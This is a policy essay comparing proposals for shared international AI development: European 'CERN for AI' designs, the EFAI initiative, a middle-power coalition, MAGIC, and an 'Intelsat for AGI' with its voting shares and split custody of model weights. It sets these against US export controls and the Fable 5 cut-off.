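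A state project would probably take longer to restore access than the Commerce Department did. Anthropic was losing customers and could argue its case in public, and one of those customers could go to court. The staff of a secret government laboratory would have neither the commercial motive nor the freedom to object. Anthropic could also work on the problem with Fable 5, because the concern was that users might get around the safeguards. If officials concluded that a model was dangerous even in the hands of an approved foreign ministry, better safeguards against outsiders would not satisfy them.

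Politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called the order a "wake-up call", according to Tom's Hardware, and proposals for independent European and middle-power projects followed. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, stresses that the American criteria were secret as well as strict. Trump's order of 2 June uses a classified test, so nobody outside the government can see what makes a model subject to special treatment. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which specifies in published law when regulators may demand access to a model. Publishing the full test could help people evade it, but the American government could still publish the grounds for cutting off an ally and a way to appeal.

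### The November rule

On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The government had announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule and had never enforced it. The rescission also removed an export control on model weights, as the law firm Holland & Knight notes in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

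Little changed immediately for model weights, since nobody had enforced the control. But it was a published category that foreign partners could have looked up before signing an agreement, and without it they have less warning of when officials will intervene. A company that wants to give an ally a copy of its weights no longer has to worry about that category, but the department could still try to stop it with a letter like the one to Anthropic. Rozenshtein regards weights as the clearest case of a technology that export law can control, so the department would be on firmer legal ground than it was in June.

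The department tightened the rules for chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers more likely than most countries to let chips reach forbidden buyers. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file reports. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals involving only preapproved organisations. In July an Emirati assistant foreign minister, Omran Sharaf, had told Axios that trusted partners should help to shape such controls rather than have them imposed. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, but does not need those countries' consent.

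The bureau also restricted what foreign owners may do with chips. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, even if it began doing so after it bought the chips. Centres that were already supplying them have 90 days to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future purchases. The rule closes an obvious way around the controls on China, and operators with no Chinese customers lose little except time spent on paperwork. But it weakens the independence that members of a coalition such as Amodei's would gain from shared chips, because a member that sold computing power to customers the US government had ruled out would risk losing its next shipment.

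## European and middle-power projects modelled on CERN

The treaty that founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, contains a stronger promise to share than any of the American plans for AI. Twelve European states signed it in 1953. Article II bars the laboratory from any "concern with work for military requirements" and requires it to publish its experimental and theoretical results or otherwise make them generally available to everyone, including states that pay nothing. The article has no security exception, and the members can amend the treaty only by unanimous agreement.

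For about seventy years, CERN has kept its promise to share its results. In 1993 it put the software for the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee had invented there, into the public domain, so anyone could build on it without paying. Access to the laboratory has been less secure. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the member states let CERN's cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus expire in 2024. Hundreds of scientists at Russian institutes lost their places in the experiments, though they can still read the results.

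Calls for a "CERN for AI" go back at least to 2021, when Jörg Bienert, the head of the German AI Association, made one in an interview with a technology news site, mentioned in The Decoder's *Europe's €200 billion AI bet signals a new era*. In 2024 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed pooling European resources for AI research on the model of CERN. The June order against Fable 5 gave governments a more urgent reason to pursue such projects. Unlike MAGIC, a proposed treaty laboratory with a monopoly on the most advanced AI, the European projects would compete with American and Chinese developers.

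### What survives of CERN's rule

CERN's ban on military work and its requirement to publish support each other. A laboratory that does no military work has few secrets to protect, so it can publish its results. Publication also makes it hard for a member to use the laboratory for weapons research without the others noticing. Publishing a measurement of the Higgs boson's mass gives rivals no military or commercial advantage.

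A frontier model has military uses whoever builds it. Even if the laboratory turned down defence contracts, any army could download a model it published. Not all advocates of a European project want to ban military work. *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, lists better responses to threats such as cyberwarfare among the benefits. Defence against cyberattacks is a reasonable aim for a public laboratory, but the laboratory would then have secrets, which CERN does not.

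Publication also gives away more in AI than in physics. CERN publishes its measurements but keeps its 27-kilometre collider, which almost no reader could afford to copy. A trained model's weights are both the result of the experiment and a machine that others can use. If the laboratory published the weights of its drug-design model, it would give the model to everyone, including people who wanted to design a pathogen.

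Under the treaty's wording, a project could argue that giving hosted access to anyone who asked would make a model "generally available". But the owner could end that access by closing a user's account, whereas nobody can withdraw a published measurement. The project could also publish late. Under a CERN policy from 2020, the main collider experiments begin to release research-quality data about five years after collecting it, which gives their own scientists time to analyse it first. An AI laboratory could similarly publish old models once better ones were in wide use. Five years is a very long time in AI, though, and a model published today after such a delay would be older than ChatGPT.

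Of CERN's commitments to openness, publishing papers would be the easiest for an AI project to adopt. Research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internals, or that makes models more reliable, is mostly safe to publish and would help every country that uses AI. A European project could promise to publish that work with no more exceptions than CERN has, but it could not credibly promise the same for the weights of its best model.

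### The Centre for Future Generations' design

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has produced the most detailed plan for a European laboratory. Juijn and colleagues listed nine features the laboratory should have. In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) used those features to design an institution with boards, members and a legal form.

The laboratory would build general-purpose AI that people can trust. Its researchers would study how models work and why they fail, scale up promising methods into advanced systems, develop applications for social problems and improve hardware. Most of them would work at one main site, with one to five separate computing centres. Juijn and colleagues put the cost at 30 to 35 billion euros over three years, largely for computing power, which they consider too much for any single European government or company.

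Petropoulos and colleagues expect core funding from the EU, member countries and selected companies. Industry would also pay for particular programmes, and the laboratory would earn money by licensing its technology and renting out computers. Licensing is hard to reconcile with CERN's publication rule, because few companies will pay for something the laboratory gives away. The laboratory would therefore publish less if it had to earn more.

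Juijn and colleagues want openness where it is responsible and security where it is necessary. Petropoulos and colleagues would therefore split the research into two parts. Programme directors would have considerable freedom to choose some problems and fund universities and companies to work on them. In-house teams would work closely together on the others, which makes it easier to keep sensitive results within the organisation. Someone would have to decide which projects belonged in which part, and a project could move from one to the other as its results became more powerful. A university could then lose access to research it had helped to start.

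Juijn and colleagues also reject a fixed rule on releasing models openly in favour of an "adaptive" approach, which in practice means deciding case by case. This is sensible, since a model that is harmless this year may look different after someone finds a new use for it. But it gives outsiders no guarantee that any model will be released, whereas CERN's founders permanently committed to openness in 1953, before the laboratory had any results.

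The benefit-sharing scheme is closer to an agreement among contributors than a promise to humanity, because the participating governments and businesses would divide the gains. If the laboratory trained a drug-design model, the governments and companies that had paid for it would have the first claim, which they could take as access for their hospitals, a licence or income. Other firms could build on the laboratory's basic research, and scientists everywhere could read whatever the laboratory judged responsible to publish. A hospital in Ghana would have no claim on the model, though it might eventually buy the medicines.

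The member countries would keep ultimate control through a Member Representative Board. Two independent groups of experts would advise the board. One would check that the work matched the laboratory's mission, and the other would advise on scaling up and deploying models. Much of their advice would be public, so the members would find it awkward to withhold a model for no good reason. But neither the experts nor a company that had co-funded the model could force its release.

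An individual member's power would depend on the voting rule and on where the computers were. If a majority could restrict a model, Estonia could lose access to one it had helped pay for, while a veto for every member would let one government block a release that all the others wanted. If three countries each hosted a computing centre with a copy of the model, no single host could cut off the rest. Aschenbrenner's and Belfield's plans would instead put the computers in the United States.

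### Founders, later members and the law

Petropoulos and colleagues propose that the first members be the EU states, the other countries of the European Economic Area, and trusted partners in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Membership would have several tiers, so that more countries could join later without getting the most sensitive technology. For example, Brazil might join a lower tier and receive applications and training but no model weights.

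Tiered access makes broad membership possible. A laboratory that had to share everything with every member would probably admit few countries, because a single theft could expose its best model. A state in a lower tier would pay some of the cost while the other members judged how far to trust it. A country such as Brazil would want to know in advance what it had to do to move up, and whether the founders could move it down again.

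The legal form would affect how firmly members could rely on their shares. Petropoulos and colleagues favour a joint undertaking, after commissioning The Good Lobby, a non-profit, to compare the options. The EU can create joint undertakings for research under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. An existing one, EuroHPC, runs a network of supercomputers. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that this form combines public accountability with enough flexibility to act like a start-up.

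A joint undertaking would be a body under EU law, so a university or company that the laboratory shut out could ask the EU's judges to annul the decision. The American coalition plans lack such a court. The judges could check whether the laboratory had followed its own rules and given reasons, but they would probably hesitate to overrule experts on whether a model was dangerous, and a case could take years. Still, the prospect of having to justify a refusal in court would discourage arbitrary ones.

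EU law weakens the protection because the member states create a joint undertaking through a Council regulation, usually by a qualified majority, and can amend it in the same way. The United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada have no vote in the Council, so the EU could change the founding rules without their consent. They would need a separate agreement with the EU to guarantee their access. Changes to CERN's treaty, by contrast, need the consent of every member.

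The other weakness is Article 346 of the same treaty, which lets a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to the essential interests of its security. A state that hosted a computing centre might try to use this to keep a model's details from other members. The laboratory's founders could limit the risk by agreeing beforehand which information each host must share.

### The European Future AI Initiative

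European governments have so far committed to something much smaller. On 2 December 2026, at a summit in Paris, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), describes it as a pooling of public computing capacity and private investment. Von der Leyen told the summit that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). She wanted Europe to invest where dependence was riskiest.

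The states are setting up a European digital infrastructure consortium, a legal form that lets several EU countries run a shared digital project, and will put their computing time into it. The consortium will be the shareholder of a non-profit company that runs the laboratory. The news site Libnanews reports that the laboratory will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. An advisory committee of scientists and entrepreneurs, serving in a personal capacity, will help choose the laboratory's leaders, its first research topics and the rules for using public computers.

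The arrangement keeps ministers away from individual projects, which should reassure scientists. But the states will own the company through the consortium and supply much of its computing power. If the laboratory wanted to publish a model and the shareholders objected, its independence would depend on the company's statutes and on whether it could find computing power elsewhere.

Private partners have initially committed 800 million euros over five years. They include AMD, an American chip designer, and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the Lidl supermarkets. The Élysée values the first phase at more than a billion euros. Much of this will not be cash, since the companies' share includes computing time and help from engineers. The announcement does not break down each company's contribution or specify how much money the laboratory will receive.

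AMD's role gives the United States some influence over a project meant to reduce dependence on it. Washington could probably use a letter like the one it sent to Anthropic to cut off the laboratory's access to AMD's own machines or engineers immediately. The laboratory would be safer if AMD contributed hardware or cash instead.

The seven states are also studying whether to provide 100 million hours on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, in each of the five years. That equals about 11,400 chips running day and night. In 2024 Juijn and colleagues counted some 32,000 AI chips, most of them from an older generation, in the eight EuroHPC supercomputers combined. The offer would therefore be generous by the standards of European public research, but small next to the cluster of 100,000 GPUs that Elon Musk's company xAI had just started using when Juijn and colleagues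 wrote.

The usefulness of the computing time will also depend on which chips the states provide and whether researchers can use many of them together. Training a large model requires thousands of closely connected chips for weeks, and the same number of hours spread over seven countries would mostly suit smaller experiments. The founders have not said which sites will provide the hours. *IA*, in the Luxembourg business magazine Paperjam, reports that each state's exact commitment is still open, though the laboratory is due to start work in 2027.

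Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* presents EFAI as a joint effort on frontier models that would reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. According to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, a Polish newspaper report, its researchers will look beyond today's large language models to models of the physical world, new training methods, simulation and tools for scientific discovery. EFAI is therefore better understood as a research programme than as an AGI project, although others could use its discoveries about training methods to build AGI.

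The founders also call the laboratory an open-science project, which brings it closest to CERN's rule. They hope researchers will start companies when results have commercial value. According to Libnanews, the announcement does not specify which licences will apply to published results, models or weights, so outsiders do not yet know what they may reuse.

Suppose one of the laboratory's science tools were a drug-design model. Under a permissive licence, anyone could use it, including a pharmaceutical company in Boston or a university in Nairobi, and most such licences cannot be revoked for copies people already have. A licence for non-commercial research would cover the university, but the company would have to negotiate access. If the founders gave European start-ups exclusive rights, European taxpayers might gain jobs, while the university would have to pay. All three choices are defensible,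 but only the permissive licence resembles CERN's release of the web.

The best time to set a rule on publishing results is before the laboratory opens, which the founders expect in the second quarter of 2027. Until then, adopting a general rule means giving up little because there are no valuable results to share. After a success, any company seeking exclusive rights would be a known firm with a good argument and perhaps a minister's support. A rule that requires publication unless a named body finds a specific danger would leave room for safety concerns. The rule should be hard for a majority of shareholders to change.

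### Whether the label misleads

The name "CERN for AI" already covers projects that have little in common. The Decoder reported in February 2025 that four planned European computing centres, equipped with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, would follow a CERN-like model because they were public-private partnerships open to all companies. These centres would rent out machines, while the laboratory proposed by Petropoulos and colleagues would produce its own models and restrict some of them. Neither project promises to publish its results as CERN does, which people who support them because they like CERN may not realise.

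Petropoulos and colleagues say that they cannot copy CERN's research structure, and they start instead from ARPA, the US Advanced Research Projects Agency. ARPA gives its programme managers money and freedom to pursue a particular goal. The agency, now called DARPA, has been part of the Defense Department since it began in 1958. It is reasonable to borrow a good way of choosing projects from a military agency, but the proposal's reputation for peaceful and open science is borrowed from CERN.

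CERN also had an easier problem because no company wanted to build its collider, so the member states did not have to compete with richer rivals or worry about who would sell the results. They could publish everything without giving up anything they wanted to keep. In AI, a member that finances a successful model will see competitors in other countries use whatever the laboratory gives away.

Supporters can reply that the label refers to pooling resources, and that CERN is good evidence that pooling works. European states have jointly funded the laboratory for seven decades, through many changes of government, and made it the leader in its field. Juijn and colleagues use the comparison mainly to argue that countries too small to do important research alone can do it together. Trust in CERN also has some practical value, since scientists may accept a lower salary to work at a European public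 laboratory rather than a company in California.

The reply justifies comparing the project with CERN as a way of organising and paying for research, but not letting the public assume that the results will be open. An honest founding document would state which parts of CERN's rule the project keeps. A commitment to publish all safety research would be a good start.

### Whether the money is enough

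The sums are small by industry standards. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta were investing nearly 320 billion dollars in AI in 2025, according to The Decoder, and Tom's Hardware reported that their capital spending plans for 2026 had reached about 725 billion. The Centre for Future Generations' laboratory would have at most about 12 billion euros a year, less than a fiftieth of the 2026 figure, and EFAI's private commitments come to 160 million euros a year. Much of the companies' equipment will serve customers instead of training new models, so the real gap is smaller than these figures suggest, but it remains.

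Other European funding is spread over several programmes. SPRIND, the German agency for breakthrough innovation, is running a 125 million euro challenge for new AI laboratories. SPRIND (2026) announced in July that ten teams from five countries could each receive up to 26.5 million euros. The budget would cover fewer than five teams at that maximum, so SPRIND will presumably drop some. The EU also plans seven large computing sites. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reports that three could receive up to a billion euros each from the EU and four up to 500 million each. The winners are expected in early 2027. Their sites could give a European laboratory more computing power, but someone would have to pay for the laboratory's use of them.

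Petropoulos and colleagues answered the objection about money in early 2025, just after DeepSeek, a Chinese company with relatively few resources, had released a strong model. They argued that progress had come to depend less on imitating huge amounts of human text and more on rewarding models for correct answers after the main training and letting them compute for longer before answering. In their view, the richest company may not win while methods are changing, and research into reliability could influence the field's direction.

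The argument works well for a laboratory that wants to do good research or stay a little behind the leaders. It is much less convincing for one that wants to lead, because the big companies can adopt a more efficient method as soon as they learn of it and then apply more computing power to it. They would learn of it immediately if the European laboratory published its methods, as a laboratory modelled on CERN would.

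A modest budget makes the promise to share easier to keep. If a European model is no more capable than models people can already download, withholding it protects nobody, and officials would struggle to justify it. A European laboratory that surpassed those models would have to make the same decisions about dangerous abilities as an American one. EFAI can probably practise open science because it is not trying to build the most capable model.

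### Leicht's coalition

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) asks what it would take for middle powers to reach the AI frontier. Middle powers are states that are rich and capable but much weaker than the United States or China. He wrote the essay in June, days after the US government cut off Fable 5, and was struck that officials had barely considered allies, who lost the model as a side effect of domestic cybersecurity policy. Leicht had previously been sceptical that middle powers should build frontier models, and he still thinks their best course is to negotiate secure access, adopt American AI well and make the United States depend on them in return.

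Leicht's argument assumes that the owners of the best AI systems gain a decisive economic and military advantage, and that allies cannot rely on the American government because neither Congress nor economic interest reliably restrains the president. If both are true, he argues, a country without its own frontier system is at the mercy of those who have one, and should accept almost any sacrifice to get one. Leicht says that evidence for both assumptions is accumulating. He adds that readers who find the resulting plan absurd may take it as a demonstration that the goal is unrealistic.

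The 19-day interruption in foreign access to Fable 5 is better evidence for the unreliability of access to American models than for the decisive advantage. Most foreign users presumably managed with older models. An interruption of several years, with a more capable model, would be better evidence of what a country loses without one, but by then it would be too late to start building.

No middle power could do this alone, so Leicht proposes a coalition of liberal democracies, most likely founded by the EU, Canada and Australia. He would invite the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea to join when they reconsidered their alignment with the United States, and offer cooperation to countries such as Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand. The coalition would need to combine its members' resources. Europe has money and industry but no frontier laboratory and too little computing power. Canada and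 Britain have researchers, Japan and South Korea make essential parts of the chip supply chain, and Australia, Canada and Norway could host data centres.

This also answers the objection about money, but only if governments treat the project as a strategic asset and stop expecting a commercial return. Leicht thinks that investors will not fund it, since even well-funded companies near the frontier struggle to profit from being second. He scorns programmes with lofty aims and small budgets, which he expects to produce their first results after American superintelligence is already in use. He wrote this before EFAI existed, but the criticism would apply if EFAI's founders claimed to be securing Europe's independence at the frontier. It is less fair to a laboratory that offers open research on other kinds of AI.

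### Buying off the members

Leicht worries most that the United States would break up the coalition by making offers to one member at a time. Washington could offer Britain huge data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls, which he doubts Britain would refuse. It could also threaten trade or military cooperation. Each country that left would take its researchers or sites with it and give the remaining members more reason to seek their own bargains. He would therefore rather start with a few committed states than with a long list.

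Events in June support him, since Britain sought an exemption only for itself and European governments joined Pax Silica during the cut-off. Each government's choice was sensible for it, so a coalition would find such choices hard to prevent.

Leicht proposes that members commit most of the resources at the outset, including money, staff and access to infrastructure, in a form they could not easily take back. An American offer would then be less attractive, because a member that left would lose much of what it had contributed. He admits that this would be politically difficult for governments. Parliaments usually approve spending year by year and are reluctant to bind their successors.

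European governments have nonetheless made a similar commitment. In the treaty behind the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, the members promised "irrevocably and unconditionally" to provide their share of its capital. They have paid in about 80 billion euros, more than twice the budget of the Centre for Future Generations' laboratory. They did so during a debt crisis that threatened all of them, and Leicht expects one or two more cut-offs to change minds about AI. However, money is the easiest resource to commit irrevocably. A state cannot pledge its researchers, who may take jobs in California, and it could always switch off a data centre on its own territory.

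The precommitment that stops Washington from tempting members away would also reduce their influence over their partners. Belfield's staged funding would let partners stop paying after a broken promise. But under Leicht's scheme, Canada would have paid most of its contribution before the first model was ready. If the other members then decided that the model was too dangerous to run in Canadian hospitals, Canada could no longer threaten to withhold the next payment.

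The coalition could lock in the members' shares along with their contributions. For example, it could send each new model to data centres in several member countries as soon as it was trained, so that no member would have to ask for access later. But every extra copy would be another target for thieves, and a departing member could keep the model. If the United States then tried to win over a wavering ally, a deal would be worth more to both sides, because the United States would gain the coalition's model as well as the ally.

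## Treaty projects with a monopoly: MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI

Leicht's coalition would have to compete with American and Chinese laboratories for years. Other designs would end the competition with a treaty under which a single joint project builds the most advanced AI and members ban such work everywhere else on their territory. The ban might prevent a race, and would leave fewer copies of the model to guard. But if the project withheld what it had promised, other countries would have no other supplier.

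### MAGIC

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest of these designs, a consortium that would be the only institution in the world legally allowed to train models above a set amount of computing power. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ operations (individual additions and multiplications) during training. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about twenty times that limit, so the ban would have covered the kind of model already on sale.

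Member governments would make cloud companies block training runs above the computing limit, and would check one another's enforcement. They would also track advanced chips and refuse to export them, or the equipment to make them, to states that stayed outside or broke the rules. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from less computing power. Hausenloy and colleagues would respond by lowering the limit, so the monopoly would grow. A national laboratory that could legally train its own drug-design model in the first year might have to ask the consortium for one in the fifth. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the ban to exempt narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging, but a limit on computing power would apply equally to large narrow models and general ones.

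The consortium's researchers would work at one of the most secure sites on Earth, on computers with no connection to the internet. They would undergo background checks and lifestyle monitoring, know only their own part of the work, and face prison for disclosing secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues would put the site in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore. A neutral host avoids a weakness of Belfield's and Aschenbrenner's plans, in which the state most able to break the promise also guards the computers. The United States would still have influence, since many exporters now need a US licence to send advanced chips to Singapore.

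The researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and redesign them until they could prove the models safe. They would build stronger models only once they had a proof, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. Nobody currently knows how to produce such a proof, so countries that had renounced their own frontier research might wait indefinitely for a general-purpose model.

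Some benefits would probably come sooner. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first results from narrow scientific systems, such as successors to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The consortium would check that a discovery, say a cancer drug, posed no danger, then share it with every member, because sharing information costs almost nothing. This is the most believable part of the promise because members would receive the drug, not the model that designed it.

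Hausenloy and colleagues are much vaguer about general-purpose systems. They write that members would have to share the gains equitably and that the consortium would create a mechanism for this. If 190 members split 190 billion dollars equally, Iceland and India would each receive a billion. If they split it by population, Iceland would get about 9 million and India about 34 billion. If they split it by contribution, most would return to the countries that had paid for the project. Hausenloy and colleagues do not choose among these methods, or explain how members would vote, who would decide whether a discovery was safe to release, or what a member could do if it received nothing. They also deliberately leave aside whether the ban is politically feasible and what laws would enforce it.

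Secrecy would make it harder for members to protect themselves. Under the proposal, many countries would join the ban but few would take part in the most advanced research, and staff would vet findings before sharing them, even with scientists from member states. A government excluded from that research could not tell whether the consortium had found nothing useful or was withholding a discovery.

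Hausenloy and colleagues offer two treaties as precedents for sharing. The Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, is a good one, because its rich members pay into a fund that helps poorer members switch to alternatives. Hausenloy and colleagues also credit the TRIPS Agreement on intellectual property with giving poorer countries access to medicines, but it is a worse precedent because it mainly obliges governments to grant patents, which keep prices high. Poorer countries got cheaper drugs through its exceptions, which let a government license a local factory to copy a patented medicine, but no government could do the same with a model kept on a sealed computer in another country.

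### How Intelsat shared its satellites

Intelsat, founded in 1964 to own and run a single worldwide system of communications satellites, had written rules on most of the matters that MAGIC leaves open. The United States was far enough ahead to build the system alone, but it chose a joint one partly to win over poorer countries during the Cold War, according to William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025). Officials also feared that AT&T would otherwise build a system that served only rich countries. Congress set up a private company, Comsat, to represent the United States and manage the satellites.

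Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966), each member paid a percentage of the costs, called its quota, and received the same percentage of ownership and votes. Negotiators based the quotas on expected telephone traffic, which gave the United States about 61 per cent. Existing quotas would shrink as countries joined, but later members could hold no more than 17 per cent combined. The American share therefore could not fall below 61 × 0.83, or just over 50 per cent.

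On 14 kinds of decision, including budgets, charges and the type of satellite, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by 12.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points together, so the United States also needed some European support. After 60 days of disagreement, 8.5 extra points were enough for certain decisions needed to complete the system, so the United States could proceed without European support. In practice, the members settled most matters unanimously.

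Intelsat's terms for users were generous to poorer countries. Any state in the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations body for telecoms, could apply to join, and Intelsat's governing committee set a single rate per unit of satellite use. Nigeria, which joined in December 1965, paid the same rate as the United States. But each country also needed a ground station. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 342* (1966), the president told US officials to encourage selected poorer countries to build stations with their own resources, and not to request special funds to help them.

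By 1969 Intelsat's satellites covered every inhabited continent. Its single rate later became a subsidy, because when competitors forced Intelsat to cut prices in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor ones too. The subsidy and the end of the Cold War gave rich members reasons to lose interest, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. The promise of equal service lasted for decades, but it depended on the larger members' continued support.

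Members also shared technology. Contractors had to disclose the inventions and technical data that came directly from Intelsat's work, and members could use them royalty-free, but only to make equipment for Intelsat's own system. Rockets were exempt. For example, a German engineer could study a new antenna to bid for Intelsat's next contract but could not put it in a rival satellite.

American control of Intelsat declined more or less as planned. The 1964 agreement was temporary, and the United States had promised to negotiate permanent terms. These took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent and gradually took management away from Comsat. American negotiators had accepted the loss of control in advance in exchange for a quick deal on favourable terms, and all sides expected the American lead in technology to shrink.

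### Symphonie

In June 1967 France and West Germany, both founding members of Intelsat, agreed to build two communications satellites of their own, called Symphonie. According to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), they hoped to strengthen European industry, win more Intelsat contracts and avoid a minor role in satellite communications. The United States already had a policy for such projects, and Rostow (1967) circulated the latest version to government departments that July in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)*. The policy allowed departments to refuse satellite technology and launches to a country that would use them against the principle of a single global system, even for an experimental satellite.

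Intelsat's permanent terms would allow regional systems that did it no significant economic harm. In January 1971, a State Department official told Comsat that the American government planned to help launch such a system only if two thirds of Intelsat's members approved it (Johnson, in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*). He thought there was "only the remotest possibility" of such a vote if the United States objected that the system would harm Intelsat, so Washington expected to decide the outcome even though every member had a vote.

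France and Germany planned to launch their Symphonie satellites on a European rocket, Europa, but it failed and they had to ask the United States. The three governments exchanged notes in June 1974, recorded in the State Department's *Launching of French-German Symphonie communications satellites*. American rockets put the satellites into orbit in December 1974 and August 1975, but the launch contract allowed only experimental and humanitarian uses, according to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*. *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*, a history by Airbus, which inherited much of Europe's satellite industry, attributes the ban on commercial use to the State Department.

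Protecting Intelsat's income explains that condition better than security does. A Symphonie that carried paid telephone calls would have reduced that income. The United States had reasons to keep rocket technology from France, which was building nuclear missiles, but launching a satellite for the French did not give them a rocket. Anyone who depends on a shared monopoly therefore faces the additional risk that its leading member may withhold something harmless to protect the monopoly.

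The policy also hurt the United States. Historians generally agree that it influenced Europe's decision in July 1973 to build its own rocket, Ariane, which later won most of the commercial launch market. Building their own expertise may also have helped the Europeans inside Intelsat. The CIA saw some evidence of this in the share of work going to contractors outside the United States, which rose from zero on Intelsat's first generation of satellites to 28 to 37 per cent on the fourth. Intelsat's members could develop a rival system if they managed without American help, whereas a member of an AGI monopoly would break the treaty by developing a rival.

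### MacAskill's design

In January 2026 MacAskill published a plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" through Forethought, the research organisation where he works. He included exact shares and a draft treaty so that others could criticise them, and warned that the specifics were almost certainly wrong.

The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to chip production. MacAskill would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join, though both could become ordinary members. Very large companies could also invest.

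The project would pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AI, and would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would need its approval to use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model. That limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's, though the project could change it.

Under Intelsat for AGI, the United States would own 52 per cent of the project and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Countries in good standing, meaning those that follow the project's basic rules, would share 10 per cent, whether or not they had joined. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to new members and companies. Votes would be proportional to ownership, except that companies would have none.

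Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority of votes, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. These include deploying a model, releasing its weights, limiting the values developers train into it, and amending the treaty. According to MacAskill's summary of the plan, two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) must also agree to a major decision, but his draft treaty omits this condition.

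### A vote that the United States opposes

Suppose the project has built a drug-design model, and Germany proposes to let hospitals in every country in good standing use it through hosted access. The United States objects that someone might bypass the safeguards and design a pathogen. For simplicity, this example counts each percentage point of ownership as one vote, including the reserved 10 per cent. If every other holder supports Germany, the proposal gets 48 votes, which is less than a simple majority and well short of the 66.7 needed for a major decision such as deploying a model. The founders' rule would not help, because eight founders in favour cannot make up for the missing votes.

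| In favour | Votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision, draft treaty | Major decision, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Everyone except the United States | 48 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| United States and all non-founders | 85 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| United States and all other founders | 67 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Suppose the hospitals already have the model and the United States wants to cut them off. The draft treaty lists "when to deploy a model" as a major decision but does not mention withdrawing one. Unless withdrawal counts as a major decision, the United States can order it alone, as it did with Fable 5. If it does count, the United States needs another 14.7 votes, and allies who vote together can keep the hospitals connected. Allies would gain more from adding withdrawal to the list than from a few extra percentage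 points of ownership.

The allies' power also depends on who buys the 23 per cent for sale. If companies buy all of it, and the reserved 10 per cent carries no votes because it belongs partly to non-members, only the founders' 67 votes would remain. The United States would have 78 per cent of them and could take major decisions alone under the draft treaty. If the two-thirds threshold applied to all the equity instead, the United States would need the support of nearly all the other founders. MacAskill does not specify which he means, and the question would arise immediately because the founders would hold most of the shares before the later sales.

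The draft treaty also allows amendments with only two thirds of the votes, so the United States and one rich investor with 15 per cent could rewrite the benefit-sharing clauses against the wishes of all the other founders. A unanimity rule like CERN's would prevent this.

### Split custody of the weights

A government about to control superintelligence might ignore a vote, so MacAskill adds physical safeguards. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in the other founders' territory, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders so that six of the nine would have to cooperate to decrypt them. A footnote in the version that Forethought posted on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing, a standard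 cryptographic method.

The method works because it takes two points to determine a straight line. Suppose the key that decrypts the weights is the number 7. The project picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 3x + 7. It gives Canada the point (1, 10), Japan the point (2, 13) and Germany the point (3, 16), and then destroys the key. Any two countries can draw the line through their points and find the key where it crosses the vertical axis. One country alone cannot, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. To require six countries, the project would use a curve of the form y = 7 + ax + bx² + cx³ + dx⁴ + ex⁵, which it takes six points to determine. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which five or fewer shares reveal nothing about the key.

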